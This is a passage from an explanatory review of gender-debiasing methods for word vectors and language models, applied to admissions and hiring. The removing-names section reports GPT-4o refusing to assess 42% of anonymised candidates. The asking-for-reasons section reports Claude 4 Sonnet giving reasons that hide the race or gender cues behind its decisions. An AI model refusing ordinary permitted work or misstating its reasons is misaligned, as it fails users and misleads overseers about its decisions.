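Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the association survives both methods. They took the 500 words most associated with men in the original vectors and the 500 most associated with women, excluding words listed as inherently gendered. They then used a program to divide the words' debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and for 85.6% in the gender-neutral GloVe.

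Adding a third number to each vector shows how this can happen. Let "nurse" be (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and "engineer" be (−0.48, 0.64, −0.6), where the first number is the word's position along the gender direction. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, 0.64, 0.6) and (0, 0.64, −0.6). Neither word is now closer to "she" than to "he", but the third number still separates them. If "receptionist" and "caregiver" also have a high third number, "nurse" stays near those words, which people also associate with women.

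Some words in the clustering test, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", have related meanings and would probably cluster even without gender bias, so 92.5% may overstate the problem for occupations. Gonen and Goldberg therefore also counted how many of each occupation's 100 nearest neighbours had originally been associated with men. The correlation between this count and the occupation's original gender association fell from 0.75 to 0.61 with the first method and only from 0.82 to 0.79 with the second.

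Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias. A classifier that learns to favour certain applicants could still pick up the remaining pattern, because it learns from all the numbers in a vector. But their study did not test a decision, and the smaller gap on WinoBias shows that hiding part of the association can still change what a system does.

### Erasing whatever a classifier can find

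Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions to remove. Their method, *iterative null-space projection*, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, which adds up the numbers in a vector with different weights, to predict gender.
2. Remove the direction given by its weights from every vector, using the same formula as before. This classifier can no longer tell the vectors apart.
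3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

In the three-number example, the second classifier would find the third number. Removing that number would make "nurse" and "engineer" identical. If it also distinguished caring work from technical work, the vectors would lose part of their meaning along with the stereotype.

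On real word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender association from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found nearly disappeared. Ten rounds of removing learned directions reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from word pairs. However, a small neural network, which can combine a vector's numbers in more complicated ways, still predicted the association correctly for 85.0% of words after 35 rounds.

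The researchers then applied the method to predicting occupations from biographies. The gap in the table is a type of average difference between men's and women's true positive rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Representation of the biography | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
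| BERT, an early language model | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The method cut the gap by about half with both kinds of vector, but it also lowered accuracy by five or six points. It left names and pronouns in the biographies. Even so, with summed word vectors, it reduced the correlation between the gaps and women's share of an occupation to 0.43, compared with 0.71 when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns.

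#### What later methods guarantee

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the average male vector and the average female vector. This single step kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of removal did, and it disturbed the other relations between words less. However, the 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores.

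Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one step can be enough. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the same for both genders. Their formula makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that varies with gender, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

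The guarantee has two limits. It holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the formula, so it may not hold exactly for next year's applicants. It also covers only linear classifiers. If half the women have the value −2 and half have +2, while every man has 0, both genders average 0, but anyone who squares the value can identify every woman. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) addresses the second limit by using neural networks to find what to remove, though a different network might still find gender information that these missed.

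He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that whenever gender and the task are correlated, giving men and women the same average representation either creates gender differences within task categories or makes the representation useless to a linear classifier for the task. Suppose 80% of men are engineers and 20% are nurses, with the reverse for women. If a representation gives every engineer 1 and every nurse 0, men average 0.8 and women 0.2. Adding 0.6 to every woman's number makes the averages equal, but female engineers now have 1.6 and male engineers 1, so the number can be used to tell them apart. The averages can be equal both overall and within each occupation only if engineers and nurses have the same average, and then the number no longer helps a linear classifier predict occupation.

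A university can also choose between making male and female applicants look alike overall and making equally qualified ones look alike. The second is closer to what an applicant would call fair. He and colleagues offer a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each category of the task. On chest X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. They tested it only on images, but the proof applies to any vectors.

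### Switching off features inside a model

All the methods so far need examples labelled by gender, and balancing also needs examples of male nurses and female professors. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, introduces SHIFT, a method for cases where the training data contain neither. SHIFT relies on a person's judgement instead. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that convert a model's internal numbers into a larger set of features that people can often interpret.

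The researchers started with the classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. They found 67 features that affected its decisions and looked at the text that activated each one. They switched off 55 that they judged irrelevant to the occupation, such as features that promoted words associated with women. As an optional final step, they retrained the classifier on the same unbalanced data. The last column of the table shows how often the output matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%.

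| Classifier | Correct occupation | Worst group | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, though it used none. But the language model had only 70 million parameters, and the task may have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on the remaining text. Using an early layer of the model, the classifier was right 93.7% of the time overall and 89.2% of the time for the group it did worst on. At the layer SHIFT had used, deletion reached only 86.5%.

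One of SHIFT's creators accepted the criticism in a comment, adding that SHIFT might have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. SHIFT still has an advantage over deleting words, which requires knowing in advance which ones to delete, because it can reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of, such as membership of a robotics club.

### Editing a model while it judges candidates

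*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested an internal edit on hiring decisions, which are closer to decisions about students. Models read real information technology CVs, with names and pronouns changed to signal race and gender, and decided whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps were small. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture, or a statement that only the top 10% of candidates should get through. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial gaps. Deleting the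 passages about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

The edit shifts the model's internal numbers as it reads. For gender, the researchers averaged these numbers over texts about men and over texts about women, and took the direction *u* between the two averages. They then moved every vector *v* to the midpoint *b* along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

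If texts about men average 2 along *u* and texts about women average 6, every candidate's value is set to the midpoint, 4. Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula would set it to 0, a value that may never have occurred in training. When Karvonen and Marks tried setting it to 0, the Gemma 3 models were severely damaged.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, although the researchers had calculated the directions from a separate set of artificial texts. It also worked when the only cue to race was an association with a historically Black college, which deleting names would have left in place. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models.

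The edit probably also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient. In the realistic setting, the model accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks regard such changes mainly as the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally sized groups by raising the lower one would add only 6 points to the average, and the acceptance rate rose by 13.5. A university would have to reset its threshold after such an edit.

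All the vacancies were in one male-dominated field, so the test cannot show whether the edit removes gaps that match gender stereotypes. The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a school that uses a commercial chatbot through a website cannot apply it.

Newer work is still mostly finding what to edit. *Fairness Pruning* compares prompts that differ only in a demographic cue and identifies the neurons that react differently, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. It leaves reducing the bias to later work.

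### Asking for fairness or for reasons

Schools can change a prompt without access to the model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the Japanese study, tested prompt changes with 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, twelve male and twelve female names, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no special instruction, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The preference was similar for nurses, doctors, secretaries and finance managers, so it was mainly a general preference for women rather than an occupational stereotype.

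The researchers then told the models in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely. Women's advantage was still 0.14 points, and the small reduction could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, while Karvonen and Marks tried four. An instruction to be neutral also had almost no effect on the scores in the Bocconi study.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two other prompts on seven older models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4. One asked the model to explain its answer, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly. Neither reduced bias consistently. With one of them, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV.

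The study's measure of bias makes the comparison between prompts hard to interpret. It is 1 minus the *p*-value of the difference between genders, so a tiny gap in a very large sample can score almost as high as a huge gap. Asking for reasons had a clearer effect on hiring, making the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate of any gender. A university that added such a request for transparency could reject many more applicants.

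The model's stated reasons do not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one pair, it excused the CV's weak format when the name was Tamika Williams but rejected Todd Baker for the same weakness.

### Removing names and other cues

In the Japanese study, replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of women's advantage. This was bound to happen, because the two versions had differed only in the name. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but real applications contain other cues. The study cites evidence that hobbies and languages can still produce bias after names are removed. Removing names or other obvious cues also left signs of gender in the recommendation letters and in the Italian questions about degrees.

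GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the candidates whose names had been replaced with placeholders, apparently because of its safety training. An admissions office would need to check for such refusals before relying on this method, especially if it treats a missing score as a low one.

### Changing the procedure

The best evidence from education is about the information given to the model. In the audit of school counselling, the models showed less bias on average when they received concrete figures instead of vague descriptions. A school could require a pupil's marks, attendance and interests before its software gives any recommendation, which would cost little. However, the audit did not compare girls directly with boys, and detailed information did not make the scoring fair in the Bocconi study.

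A careers website could also delete gender cues from a question before sending it to a chatbot, so that Emily and Jack get the same answer to the same question. That answer may still be stereotyped, since the models in the audits of advice often treated a student of unstated gender much like a man or much like a woman. The website could instead send a male and a female version of each question and show the student every course suggested in either answer. This doubles the number of requests, and there seems to be no trial of it with students.

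Whatever the method, a university has to check the result in each subject, because a correction based on the average can do harm. Suppose a model selects women at a rate 1 point higher than men in engineering and 11 points higher in nursing, an average gap of 6 points. If the university lowers women's selection rate by 6 points in every subject, the average gap becomes zero. But women are now 5 points behind in engineering, where they had been slightly ahead, and men are still 5 points behind in nursing.

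Human review is a common safeguard, but people have stereotypes of their own, and the students who wrote career plans with a biased assistant did not notice the bias. Bias is hard to notice partly because a reviewer sees one file at a time. Showing the reviewer what the model would have written if the gender cue were different would make the bias visible. Reviewers, including human readers of essays, could also record their own judgement before seeing the model's, which would keep the two independent.

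### Is it a mistake to remove gender?

Some critics think that debiasing makes models worse. A commenter on the LessWrong post about SHIFT argued that data that reflect reality are not biased, and that a model unable to represent gender cannot recognise unfairness either. The commenter said that people who do not want to act on certain truths should "consciously avoid acting on them". Bolukbasi and colleagues consider a milder objection, that the link between programmers and men could be a useful statistic in some applications. They reply that it is better to err on the side of neutrality because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes.

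The critics are right that some tasks require information about gender. Without it, a chatbot could not tell a girl which scholarships are open to women. Ignoring gender can also preserve an existing injustice. In Carlana's study, girls scored lower in mathematics when their teacher held stronger stereotypes. If such teaching lowers a girl's mark by 5 points, from 62 to 57, a gender-blind program with a pass mark of 60 rejects her but accepts a boy of the same ability who scored 62.

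Still, this does not justify leaving a learned association in place. A stereotype linking mathematics with boys would lower the girl's estimate further, when the correction should raise it. A better test, or a second look at everyone near the pass mark, would help her without a rule that treats girls and boys differently. For a language model, the advice to avoid acting on gender takes the form of an instruction in the prompt, and that method failed in realistic hiring tests.

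Karvonen and Marks's edit applies only while the model is judging candidates, so the same model can discuss gender freely at other times. A university can likewise hide gender from the program that ranks applicants but keep it in its own records. It needs those records to check whether the program selects capable women as often as capable men.

### The methods compared

| Method | What researchers showed | Tested on an educational decision? | Main failure |
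|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping words in training text | Less stereotyped pronouns after retraining | No | Expensive, and misses words not on the list |
| Balancing training examples | Accuracy for the worst group rose from 24% to 92% | No | Hardly changed the gaps among 28 occupations |
| Removing one direction from vectors | Halved the gap in a pronoun task | A similar method, in a recommender of university majors | Words still cluster by gender |
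| Iterative projection and LEACE | Projection halved gaps for biographies; LEACE blocks all linear classifiers on the data it was fitted to | No | Other classifiers can recover gender, and accuracy can fall |
| SHIFT | Accuracy for the worst group rose from 24% to 89% | No | Deleting gendered words did about as well |
| Editing internal directions | Gaps below 2.5 points in realistic hiring prompts | No | Needs access to the model, and can change acceptance rates |
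| Asking for fairness or reasons | No consistent reduction | No | Fails in realistic prompts, and asking for reasons lowers hiring rates |
| Removing names and other cues | Removed the gap when only the name differed | Partly, in letters and degree advice | Proxies and word endings remain |
| Requiring concrete information | Lower average bias in school counselling | Yes | Some gaps remain, with no direct test of girls against boys |
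| Human review | Students did not notice a biased assistant | Partly, in career plans | Reviewers see one case at a time and have stereotypes too |
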